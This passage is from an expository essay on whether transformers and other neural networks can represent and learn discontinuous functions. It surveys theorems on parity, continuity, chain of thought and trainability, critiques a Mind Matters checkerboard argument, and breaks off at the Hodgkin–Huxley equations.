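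Hahn then considers strings of bits that may end only after an even number of 1s, and has a transformer predict the probability that the string ends at a given point. As the strings get longer, the transformer's predictions become no better than guessing from how often each symbol occurs. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, can avoid this problem by storing the parity so far and flipping it at every 1, however long the string is.

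Hahn's theorem concerns a model's confidence, but a model can be right with very little confidence. If the correct answer always gets 50.01% of the probability, picking the more probable token gives perfect accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that computes parity this way for inputs of every length. It has two layers and needs a position code (the numbers that mark each token's position) that depends on the input's length.

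*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes several of the special assumptions behind such designs, but uses four layers to do so. Roughly, its transformer first measures how many 1s there are. If there are k, it then makes attention peak sharply at position k and checks whether k is even or odd. It uses ordinary softmax, and its position codes don't depend on input length, but they grow without limit as the position number rises.

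They also prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, whatever its weights. The average sensitivity of any function it computes can grow no faster than the square root of n times a power of log n, while that of parity is exactly n. Their proof allows for a jump when the model picks its token. The answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of simple polynomials in the input bits, and flipping one bit rarely changes any of those signs. The obstacle is the small number of layers, since a transformer with more layers of the same continuous parts can compute parity.

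A function that a transformer can represent may still be hard to learn. Hahn and Rofin (2024) show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that when a transformer computes parity, tiny changes to its weights cause large errors on long enough inputs. Weight settings that give high sensitivity to the input therefore fill only a small part of the space of possible settings. Hahn and Rofin use this to explain why transformers fail to compute parity on strings longer than those they trained on, even though weight settings that would do so exist.

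### The continuity and isolation theorems

Hahn's bound holds when every position can see the whole input. In a typical language model, the second position sees only two tokens, so changing the first token can change it a great deal, and that change can spread. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, extend the result to this case. They assume that

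- the number of layers is fixed, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions;
- every function inside the layers is continuous, and every attention weight is positive before normalisation;
- the token and position codes are *compact*, which here means that they stay within fixed bounds however long the prompt gets.

The rotary position codes common in current models meet the last condition, and so do the sine-wave codes of the original transformer.

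By their continuity theorem, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two prompts have the same length and last token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. Importantly, the same δ works for prompts of every length.

For a single layer, the reason is that all the attention weights before normalisation lie between two positive numbers c and C. If a share δ of the n tokens changes, the changed tokens have a combined weight of at most δnC, out of a total of at least nc, so their share of the average is at most δC/c. The last token has to stay the same because it also feeds into the output directly, without any averaging. With more layers, early positions may change a lot, as in the example of the second position, but only a small share of the input to a late enough position has changed. Pasten and colleagues show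 that the badly affected early positions remain a small share of all positions at every layer.

The ratio C/c is the exponential of the gap D used above. It is about 300 at the average gap in Gemma 2B, so δ must be about one token in 30,000 to keep the changed tokens below 1% of one head's average. The theorem guarantees that some δ exists, but that δ may be far too small to matter for ordinary prompts.

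The isolation theorem follows from continuity and concerns infinite sequences of tokens. Pasten and colleagues say that a transformer "eventually learns" a sequence if, from some point on, it gives the correct next token a higher probability than any other by at least a fixed margin. This definition doesn't involve training, so "eventually predicts" is a better description. The theorem is that if a transformer eventually predicts a sequence α, there is some δ > 0 such that it can't eventually predict any sequence β that differs from α at infinitely many positions but at no more than a fraction δ of all positions.

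To see why, take long prefixes of α and β, of equal length, that end in the same token just before a position where the sequences differ. The prefixes are so similar that the model's next-token probabilities are nearly the same after both. α's next token is the most probable by a fixed margin after α's prefix, so it is also the most probable after β's. The model therefore predicts the wrong next token for β infinitely often.

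Let α be the sequence of all zeros. For a number k, let β repeat a block of k − 1 zeros followed by a 1. The two sequences differ in 1/k of their positions. If the transformer eventually predicts all zeros, there is a δ for that sequence, and the transformer cannot eventually predict any β with k of at least 1/δ. If δ were 0.01, for example, it would fail at every period of 100 or more. So no single transformer of this kind can eventually predict every periodic sequence. It also cannot eventually predict both the all-zero sequence and one that marks the square numbers with 1s, since the share of squares among the first n numbers shrinks to zero as n grows.

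These are in-principle results, and most language models meet the assumptions, but the results still allow a lot. For any finite list of periodic sequences, some transformer predicts them all. A model can also predict correctly without a fixed margin, but with less and less confidence, which is the choice between "doubts" and "dilemmas" in the title.

A digital program with fixed memory has a similar limit if it reads the sequence one symbol at a time. With m bits of memory it has at most 2ᵐ states, so in a long enough run of zeros it must return to an earlier state and can no longer tell how many zeros it has read. No such program can predict every periodic sequence either. Its limit can be much higher, though, since 64 bits are enough to count past a billion billion.

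### Tests on real models

Pasten and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to see whether these effects appear at practical lengths.

They gave several models a line of 190 zeros to continue, and then 100 variants with randomly chosen zeros changed to 1s. With one digit changed, no model changed its prediction of the next digit in any variant. With nine changed, nearly all the models still predicted 0 every time. Changes near the end of the line had the most effect, and those near the beginning had almost none. These results fit the continuity theorem, but they are weak evidence of a defect, because a sensible person would also expect another 0 after 189 zeros and a single 1.

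The test on Python code is harder to explain away, because one token changes the correct answer. Pasten and colleagues wrote 100 functions in two versions, one correct and one with a syntax error. In one pair, the word "for" replaced an equals sign. The prompt contained two worked examples and then asked whether the last function would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave both versions the same answer in 79% of the pairs, so it was wrong about one version in each of those pairs. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the same answer to both versions in every pair. Larger versions of Gemma 3 changed their answers more often than smaller ones. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought first, did much better but still had error rates of at least 20%.

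These failures don't show that continuity is the cause. A model can also miss a syntax error because it hasn't learned to detect it, and the theorem doesn't specify the length at which failures should start. Larger models did better, which suggests that the smaller models' limit wasn't a fixed property of the design.

In the last experiment, Pasten and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a block of zeros ending in a 1, repeated once, four times or ten times, and had it continue the pattern for 505 steps. They tried periods from 2 to 40. The model copied short periods perfectly and failed beyond a critical period, which was longer when the prompt contained more repetitions. Most other models also had a critical period, but Gemma-2b and Gemma-2-2b were exceptions. The theorem applies to them too, so each model must fail at some period, but its training seems to determine whether that happens at 20 or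 far beyond 40.

Most of these models are small, and all are now old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tests on a model released in 2026. The closest study is Sato's (2026) *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, which tests a model that OpenAI released in December 2025. Sato told the model to reply with only the answer, and looked for the shortest problem it got wrong. For parity, the model was right on every string of up to four bits but answered that 11000 has an odd number of 1s. It also gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

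A limit on long prompts can't explain the parity error, because there are only 32 strings of five bits and the zigzag network above computes the parity of each one exactly with five units. The error must come from what the model learned in training. Sato also found that, in OpenAI's web interface in January 2026, GPT-5.2 often misjudged whether a string of eleven parentheses was balanced, even when it wrote out its reasoning first.

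### Ways around the theorems

Each assumption of the continuity theorem points to a way of avoiding it.

One change is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the prompt's length, n. Suppose one token's score is higher than all the others by g. Ordinary softmax gives it exp(g) times the weight of each other token. This factor is fixed, so the other n − 1 tokens together outweigh the leading token once the prompt is long enough. Multiplying the scores by log n changes the factor to n^g, which grows faster than the number of other tokens if g is more than 1. With g = 2 and 4,000 tokens, the leading token receives over 99.9% of the weight. When Pasten and colleagues made this change to existing models, the models became much more sensitive to flipped digits in the line of zeros.

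Another option is to let the position codes grow without bound, as in the four-layer transformer for parity, so that the gap between scores can too. Kozachinskiy and colleagues keep the growth slow enough for practical input lengths.

Layer normalisation offers a third way to produce a jump. This standard operation shifts a list of numbers to have a mean of zero, then divides it by its standard deviation. The list (x, −x) already has a mean of zero, and its standard deviation is |x|. Dividing gives (1, −1) for every positive x and (−1, 1) for every negative x, however small x is, so the output jumps at zero. Chiang and Cholak use layer normalisation to make their parity transformer as confident as they like.

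In practice, engineers add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the operation continuous again. It still magnifies small differences, although extremely small ones stay small. With a constant of 0.00001, an x of 0.001 becomes about 0.99, close to the full value of 1, while an x of 0.0000001 becomes only about 0.01.

The remaining possible way around the continuity limit is chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before answering. Pasten and colleagues argue that a fixed number of written steps doesn't remove the limit, because extra layers could do the same computation, and that the number of steps has to grow with the input. But their argument doesn't cover a model that always writes the most probable token, because that choice is discontinuous and the layers in their model are continuous.

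Suppose such a model must say whether most of 1,001 bits are 1s. With 501 ones, an averaging head finds a share of 0.5005, which can make "yes" slightly more likely than "no". With 500 ones, the share is 0.4995, and "no" becomes slightly more likely. The continuity theorem allows this because the probabilities are almost the same for both inputs. The model then writes the more likely word. That word is the last token on the next step, and the theorem doesn't limit the effect of changing the last token, so the model can repeat the word with a probability of 99%. Changing one bit thus reverses a confident answer after one written token. The method is fragile because the first choice depends on a very small difference in probability, and a model that sampled its tokens would make that choice almost at random.

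### Parity with a written running total

More steps help a great deal with parity. In the 11000 example, a head that weighs the five bits equally in one pass computes the share of 1s, which is 0.4. The rest of the network must output "even" at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and "odd" at 0.2, 0.6 and 1. For a string of 1,000 bits, neighbouring values are only 0.001 apart, and the network must switch between the two outputs 1,000 times, with a slope of 1,000 each time.

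If the model can write, it needs only exclusive or. It keeps a running total that starts at 0, and combines it with one bit at a time:

| Bit | Total before | Total written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last total is 0, so the number of 1s is even. A string of 1,000 bits needs 1,000 such steps, each no harder than these. Hahn and Rofin describe the benefit in terms of sensitivity. The final answer depends on every bit, but each written token depends directly on only the previous total and the next bit.

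Writing also stops errors from building up. Suppose each use of the exclusive-or network is off by 0.03. If the network passed its raw output from step to step, the errors could add up to more than one half after 17 steps, and the answer could be wrong. When the model writes a token, an output of 0.97 becomes 1, and the next step starts without an error. Digital circuits correct small voltage errors in the same way.

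The model must still find the right bit at each step in a prompt that may be very long, and softmax attention gets worse at finding one token among many as the prompt grows.

Training affects how well models use this method. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that the model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, beat the newer Qwen3 models on parity and two other step-by-step tasks, with much shorter chains of thought.

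### How much can a chain of thought compute?

A system is *Turing-complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a digital computer can. If a transformer with a chain of thought is Turing-complete, it can in principle compute any computable function, even one that gives very different outputs for similar inputs.

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic (2021) proved in *Attention is Turing-complete* that transformers can imitate any Turing machine, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) proved it by a simpler method in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a transformer of fixed size writes tokens that record each step of the Turing machine, so a computation of t steps takes a number of tokens proportional to t. The transformer uses attention to retrieve the contents of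 the machine's current memory cell from the relevant record earlier in the text.

Both proofs rely on *hard attention*, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or shares it equally if there is a tie. Hard attention is discontinuous because the whole weight moves at once when one score overtakes another. The proofs also need special ways of comparing positions. Pérez and colleagues use an unusual scoring formula, while Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation, and their numbers need more digits as the computation gets longer. The results therefore show what transformers can do with a discontinuous part. In May 2025, Pasten and colleagues noted that nobody had proved the same for ordinary softmax with bounded position codes.

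Three later results come close.

The transformer in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses averages, which are good for counting, instead of looking up exact positions. It simulates a machine that stores its data in a few counters, adds to or subtracts from them, and checks whether they are zero. A counter's value is the number of tokens of one kind in the text minus the number of another. But the model multiplies its scores by log n and can use threshold units, and the continuity theorem doesn't cover models with either feature. The method is also extremely slow, because the number of tokens it writes can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the original computation.

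Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use ordinary softmax and round the numbers inside the network, as real systems do. They keep the attention scores far enough apart that softmax leads to the same tokens as hard attention. The number of layers and the width of each layer grow with the logarithm of the number of steps in the longest computation the model has to handle, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles both. Each of these transformers can therefore only handle computations up to a certain length, but a larger one can always be built to handle longer ones.

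They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out their trial and error. Models that regularly summarised their progress and continued from the summary alone reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole text failed beyond a certain length. Making those models larger helped, but storing their numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference.

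*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (Li, Mao and Teng, 2026) uses ordinary softmax and no position codes. Its transformer has access only to a window of recent tokens, which moves forward as the transformer generates new ones. It identifies the token that just dropped out by comparing whether each kind of token occurs an odd or even number of times before and after the window moves. That is enough to imitate a general-purpose computer. But the method needs a single attention layer to compute parity over the whole window, which the one-layer theorem of Kozachinskiy and colleagues rules out for a fixed network with exact arithmetic and windows of every length. Li and colleagues instead use arithmetic whose precision grows with the window. They say that arithmetic that wraps around, so that 1 + 1 gives 0, would also work, though wrapping around is itself discontinuous.

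None of the three settles the case that Pasten and colleagues described, which still appears to be open. In that case, one fixed transformer with continuous parts, ordinary softmax and bounded codes writes a chain of thought as long as it needs.

The answer matters less than it may seem for a machine that someone could build. A laptop isn't strictly Turing-complete either, because its memory is finite, and people add more when a task requires it. Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers also grow as needed, but much more slowly than the computations they carry out. They estimate that the 16-bit numbers common in current models would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

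## Can training find a network that jumps?

A threshold unit computes a step exactly and a steep ramp approximates one, but neither is much use unless training can find the weights. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. A small change in the weights going into a threshold unit usually doesn't affect the error at all.

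### Training through a step

A threshold unit with one input x outputs 1 if wx + b is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose w = 0.3, b = −1, and the correct output for x = 2 is 1. Then wx + b is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the unit outputs 0. If we raise w to 0.31, wx + b rises to −0.38, but the output is still 0, so the error doesn't change.

If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, gradient descent finds its slope by multiplying three numbers: the output minus the target (−1), the slope of the activation function at the current total (0) and the input (2). The product is 0, so w doesn't change, even though the output is wrong. A step function's slope is 0 at every total except 0, where it is undefined.

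One way around this is to train a smooth version of the unit and round its output afterwards. The usual choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When the total z is −0.4, the sigmoid returns 0.40 and has a slope of 0.24, so the product becomes (0.40 − 1) × 0.24 × 2, or about −0.29.

Another approach is to treat the sigmoid's output as the probability that the answer is 1, and penalise the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The slope of the sigmoid then cancels out of the gradient, leaving (0.40 − 1) × 2, or about −1.2. Language models train this way on the probabilities of the next token. The jump from probabilities to a single token comes afterwards, so the gradient doesn't pass through it.

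Or we can keep the step and simply pretend during training that its slope is 1. With this substitute slope the product is −1 × 1 × 2 = −2. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the product from the weight, and the bias b changes in the same way, with an input of 1. Here is one update with a fraction of 0.1:

| Method | Gradient for w | New w | New b | New total | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
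| True slope of the step | 0 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, squared error | −0.29 | 0.33 | −0.99 | −0.33 | 0 after rounding |
| Sigmoid, probabilities | −1.20 | 0.42 | −0.94 | −0.10 | 0 after rounding |
| Substitute slope of 1 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |

The substitute slope corrects the unit in one update, and training on probabilities does so in two. The substitute slope works here because a step function never decreases. If the output is too low, increasing the unit's total can raise it but never lower it, so the update has the right direction even though its size is arbitrary.

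Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, compared these methods on a staircase with 55 steps. A smooth staircase made of sigmoids trained slowly and sometimes failed completely, because a bad starting point could leave it on a wide flat stretch. An ordinary ReLU network found a reasonable solution but was inaccurate at the jumps, and a network that treated each step as a separate class blurred the boundaries. The substitute slope gave the most accurate result in half as many training steps. The proof that it converges covers only a single layer and assumes the staircase has a limited slope, which rules out true jumps like those in the experiment.

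Engineers now use the same trick, called the *straight-through estimator*, on a much larger scale. In April 2025 Microsoft researchers released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a language model with about two billion weights, nearly all of which are −1, 0 or 1. During training the computer keeps a precise copy of each weight, rounds it before use, and applies the gradient to the precise copy as if the rounding had a slope of 1.

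### How many examples does a sharp boundary need?

Even if gradients can pass through a step, the network still has to work out from a limited number of noisy examples where the jump lies. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, calculated how many examples this takes for functions that are smooth within regions and may jump between them. Let n be the number of examples, D the number of inputs, β the smoothness of the function within each region and α the smoothness of the boundaries. The squared error, averaged over the inputs, then shrinks at least as fast as the larger of

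n^(−2β/(2β+D)) and n^(−α/(α+D−1)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The expression on the left is the cost of learning the smooth pieces, and the one on the right is the cost of finding the boundaries.

With two inputs and α = β = 2, both exponents are −2/3, so the jumps don't slow learning down, and a thousand times as many examples reduce the squared error by a factor of 100. With twenty inputs, the same increase reduces the error from the smooth pieces by a factor of about 3, but the error from the boundaries by a factor of only about 2.

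Imaizumi and Fukumizu also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, and that several standard alternatives to neural networks, including splines and kernel methods, can't reach it. These alternatives predict a weighted average of the known answers. The weights depend on where the examples lie but not on the answers, so these methods blur a boundary in the same way wherever it is. A ReLU network can instead move its folds to where the answers jump.

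But the theorem is about the network that fits the examples best, which gradient descent may not find. If training falls short of the best fit by Δ, the bound increases by Δ. The theorem also requires the limit on the size of the weights to grow with n, presumably because a sharper boundary requires steeper slopes. The theorem shows that examples contain enough information to locate a jump, but not whether training will use that information.

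Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2021), in *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions*, avoid sending gradients through the jump by splitting up the job. Their procedure

1. sorts the training examples into groups of nearby points;
2. trains a separate continuous network on each group;
3. notes which of these networks does best on each example;
4. trains another network to predict the best one for any input, and applies a threshold to its output.

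The threshold makes the combined system jump, but every trained part is continuous. Kratsios and Zamanlooy prove that such systems can approximate any function made of finitely many continuous pieces. They measure error by how far the boundaries and values of each piece are from the correct ones. By this measure, misplacing a boundary by 0.001 is a small error, whereas the worst-case error would be as large as the jump itself.

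The practical gains were modest. Compared with a plain network, the average error in predicting the next day's Bitcoin price fell by 15%, from about 960 to 820 dollars. For the S&P 500 share index, it fell by about 3%. On artificial functions with many jumps, the gains were 0.3% and 1.3% in the two tests that varied how often the jumps occurred. In one test with only 1,000 examples, the plain network was slightly better. So, at least as measured by average error, plain continuous networks already handled most of the jumps.

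### Parities hidden among a billion others

Gradient descent fails to learn some functions that a small network can represent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of d bits and trained a network to determine whether that subset contains an odd number of 1s. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is enough to represent the parity of any subset. Training became harder as d grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

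To see why, let p(x) be the network's prediction, h(x) the correct answer (−1 or 1), and g(x) the change in the prediction per unit change in some weight. The gradient for that weight is the average of (p(x) − h(x))·g(x) over all inputs. Only the average of h(x)·g(x) depends on the target, so only this part of the gradient carries information about which subset is right.

There are 2^d targets, and any two agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single function g can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions. Its squared correlations with the 2^d targets add up to at most the average of g², so the mean squared correlation is at most that average divided by 2^d.

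With 30 bits there are about a billion targets, and the informative part of the gradient is typically no more than 1/32,768 of the size of g. Training estimates the gradient from a sample, and with n examples the estimate has random noise of about 1/√n. Reducing the noise to the size of the informative part would take about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. With 100 bits, the informative part would be smaller than the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. A larger or deeper network doesn't help, because the bound holds for any design.

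This result gives little support to the argument from discontinuity. Every function on strings of bits is continuous, including parity, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound for smooth waves in many dimensions, where the hidden quantity is the wave's direction. Gradient-based training fails in both cases because there are so many unrelated candidates. People can't spot a random 30-bit parity at a glance either. The task is no longer hard in this way if the subset is known in advance, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

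The right algorithm can find the hidden subset easily. Each example gives one equation about which bits matter, and slightly more than 30 examples are usually enough to work out which of the 30 bits do, using school algebra with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that gradients computed on individual examples also contain enough information to find the subset, so the 2017 result doesn't prove that every form of gradient descent fails. The 2018 paper predicts that gradient descent would succeed from carefully chosen starting weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that a network trained on one example at a time, from suitable starting weights, can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The proof in effect builds a learning algorithm into the starting weights, so it doesn't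 apply to the random weights engineers normally use.

Ordinary training can solve easier versions of the task. If only 3 of the 30 bits matter, there are 4,060 candidate sets of bits instead of a billion. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that various standard networks learn such parities, usually after a long period with no visible improvement. Uneven inputs can also help. If each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, and answers are written as 1 for even and −1 for odd, the average answer in the 3-bit version is 0.25 when a relevant bit is 0 and −0.25 when it is 1. This difference shows which bits are relevant. With evenly distributed bits, both averages are zero. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for some input distributions, gradient-based training can learn functions that shallow networks can't express efficiently.

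Another remedy is to teach the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several small pictures, each of a line, and asked whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. When the networks received only the final answer, they learned the task for one or two pictures and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also received the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

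*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. If the training data include the running parities, one gradient update can be enough to learn parity. Without them, gradient-based training takes a very large number of steps. So whether a network learns parity depends heavily on what its training examples contain, as well as on its design.

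### Slow patterns first

Networks also tend to learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks on sums of sine waves. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

Mathematics explains this well for very wide networks. The error on the training examples can be divided into patterns, each of which shrinks to about e^(−λt) of its original size after training time t. The rate λ depends on the pattern and on the network's design. In standard networks, λ is much smaller for patterns that vary quickly with the input. A pattern whose λ is a thousand times smaller than another's takes a thousand times as long to fit, so the total error falls rapidly at first and then appears to stall.

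This tendency is often useful, because a slowly varying function is often a better guess at the values between examples. But it also makes networks slow to learn sharp edges, and a checkerboard is about the worst pattern for them because its colour changes at every square in both directions.

### The checkerboard argument

Mind Matters' *How AI Neural Networks Show That the Mind Is Not the Brain* uses the example of a checkerboard to give a training-based reason to think that networks can't match human thought. The article is part of a series that Eric Holloway, an engineer at the Walter Bradley Center for Natural & Artificial Intelligence, began in July 2022.

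Holloway first trains a small network on exclusive or, using an eleven-line introductory program, and the network gets all four cases right. Coloured as squares, the four cases form a 2 × 2 checkerboard. He then gives a more complex network the position of a square on an 8 × 8 board and trains it to return the square's colour. The error falls for a while, then levels off. The network colours many squares correctly, but its map of the board looks like abstract art. A person sees the pattern almost immediately and can easily fill in a missing square.

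He attributes the failure to how networks learn. Gradient descent needs small improvements, and these lead the network to a partial solution so different from the real pattern that no small change improves it. The reliance on small improvements that lets networks learn therefore also stops them from learning the pattern. He calls this the "fundamental stumbling block" between neural networks and human-level intelligence.

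The board is easy to represent. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 7, a square's colour depends only on whether the sum of its row and column numbers is odd or even. That sum is at most 14, so the zigzag network that computes parity gets all 64 squares right with 14 ReLU units. If Holloway's network failed, the cause must be its size or its training.

A theorem by Du, Zhai and colleagues (2019) refutes the claim that incremental learning as such must get stuck. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* proves that gradient descent from random starting weights brings the training error of a ReLU network with one hidden layer down to zero, provided that the layer is wide enough and no two training inputs are multiples of each other. We can meet the second condition by giving every input a third coordinate that is always 1. A wide enough network can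 therefore learn the colours of all 64 squares, or any other colouring of them, by small steps, although the width in the proof is impractically large.

A network that has memorised the colours of 63 squares may still guess the missing one wrongly, but changing its inputs makes a great difference. Suppose each square is one unit wide and the network receives sin(πx) and sin(πy) instead of a point's coordinates, x and y. At the centre of a square, sin(πx) is 1 in columns 0, 2, 4 and 6 and −1 in the other columns, and sin(πy) does the same for rows. The square has one colour if the two signs agree and the other if they differ. This is exclusive or, which Holloway's first network learned perfectly. The 64 squares now give only four different inputs, each shared by 16 squares, so once the network has learned 63 squares, it gets the missing one right. It also gets a board of a million squares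 right without further training.

This example relies on someone knowing the exact period of the board. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) instead use sine and cosine waves with many randomly chosen frequencies. In one test, a network had to return a pixel's colour from its coordinates, much as in the checkerboard task. The network produced blurred pictures with plain coordinates but reproduced fine detail with the waves. The waves increase the rate λ for quickly varying patterns. The designers still have to choose a suitable range of frequencies, because frequencies that are too high make the network's output inaccurate between the training points.

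A defender of the argument could reply that the designers gave the network the insight it lacked. This is partly true, because a plain network has the wrong bias for repeating patterns. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, show that beyond its training data a ReLU network continues in a straight line and a network with S-shaped units levels off. They mostly fix this with an activation function that includes a sine wave. But people don't start from nothing either. They have seen tiles, chessboards and woven cloth, and they look at the whole board at once. Holloway's network received one pair of numbers at a time and had never seen anything else. A person given the same information as a shuffled list of 64 entries such as "3, 6, red" would need more than a glance to see the pattern. If the 64 colours were chosen by tossing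 a coin, a person would have no advantage over the network.

The comparison is between two inductive biases, meaning a learner's built-in preferences among solutions that fit the same data. Unlike the plain network's bias, the human one suits checkerboards. Changing the inputs or the activation function changes the network's bias, but the network is still a neural network trained by small steps. A claim that training fails in principle would have to cover all such changes. Holloway reports one failed setup but doesn't show that other widths, starting weights, step sizes or longer training would fail too. A curve that seems to have stopped falling could also mean that the network was still learning very slowly.

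His wider conclusion, that the mind is not the brain, also requires that the brain cannot do anything neural networks cannot do. Mind Matters' *Artificial neural networks can show that the mind isn’t the brain* (2022) makes this claim, arguing that a neuron, like a threshold unit, either fires or doesn't, so it provides no gradient to learn from. But the threshold unit in the worked update above learns from a substitute slope, and researchers have used the same method to train networks of artificial neurons that communicate in all-or-nothing spikes. A system that can't use gradient descent may also learn in some other way.

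By May 2025 the reasoning on the site had changed. Mind Matters (2025) argues that the success of artificial intelligence counts against the view that the mind is a computation in the brain, because computers need fast and precise arithmetic to reach "the level of the human mind" and the brain is slow and noisy. This assumes that computers can reach that level, which contradicts the checkerboard argument.

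### Networks that exist but no algorithm can find

Researchers have proved that some good networks exist that no training method can find. The best-known proof is in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022). The paper studies inverse problems, in which a computer reconstructs something, such as a medical image, from a limited number of measurements. When many reconstructions fit the measurements, a common rule is to choose the one whose values have the smallest total size.

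A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose we want to find two unknown numbers x₁ and x₂ from one measurement, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are close to 1 and describe the measuring device. We want the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. If a₁ is larger than a₂, the answer is x₁ = 1/a₁ and x₂ = 0. If a₂ is larger, the answer is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1/a₂. So the answer jumps from about (1, 0) to about (0, 1) as a₁ falls below a₂.

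For any device, a trivial network turns the measurement into the right answer, and small measurement errors barely affect its output. Finding that network is difficult when a₁ and a₂ are available only as approximations, however precise. As with a step on real inputs, an algorithm that stops at a finite accuracy must give the same answer for some pair of devices, one with a₁ very slightly larger and the other with a₂ slightly larger. The right answers for those two devices are about 1.4 apart, so the algorithm is wrong by about 0.7 or more for at least one of them.

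Colbrook, Antun and Hansen prove a much more detailed version. For any whole number K above 2, there are families of problems for which accurate and stable networks exist, but

- no algorithm can compute a network that is correct to K digits with a probability above one half, even if it makes random choices;
- some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to the number of training examples it may need;
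- some algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a number of examples fixed in advance.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for the whole of a specially constructed family. Many practical problems have more favourable structure. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen give conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks, and they build such networks. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) mentions one important case, reconstructing images from a small number of Fourier measurements, the kind an MRI scanner makes.

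*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), whose final version appeared in 2025, deals with classification. A classifier is unstable if a tiny change to an input can change the label it gives, as when an invisible alteration makes a network misread a photograph. The paper proves that, for many simple classification problems, any training procedure that fixes the network's size and layout in advance produces an inaccurate or unstable network. Accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems, but their size has to depend on the data. This result limits a common way of training but doesn't rule out others. A separate theorem shows that, in some cases, networks that nearly minimise a standard training error exist but no algorithm can compute them with a probability above one half.

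The non-computability theorems apply to every algorithm, whether it trains a neural network, searches for a symbolic program or solves the equations directly. A critic who uses them to show that networks fall short of human thought would also need evidence that people can solve every problem in such a family, to the required number of digits, from the same approximate data.

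## Does human thought need discontinuous functions?

The argument from discontinuity also needs a premise about people, that some part of human thought requires a function that jumps. This could mean at least three things:

- some judgements have a sharp boundary, as when we hear a sound as "b" or "p" with nothing in between;
- thinking sometimes changes suddenly, as in a flash of insight or a child's move to a new stage of development;
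- reasoning works with discrete symbols, as in grammar, logic and arithmetic.

Only a sharp boundary is a jump in the sense used so far. Someone who suddenly sees how to solve a puzzle has switched from one way of responding to another, but both ways could be continuous functions. Whether reasoning needs symbols depends on how concepts work, and evidence about thresholds and timing can't settle that.

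### Are nerve impulses all-or-none?

Neurons send signals along their fibres as spikes, pulses of voltage that last about a millisecond. Textbooks call the spike all-or-none, because a weak stimulus produces no spike and any stimulus above a threshold produces one of nearly the same size. McCulloch and Pitts based their threshold unit on this behaviour.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in a squid's giant nerve fibre. The main one is

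C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

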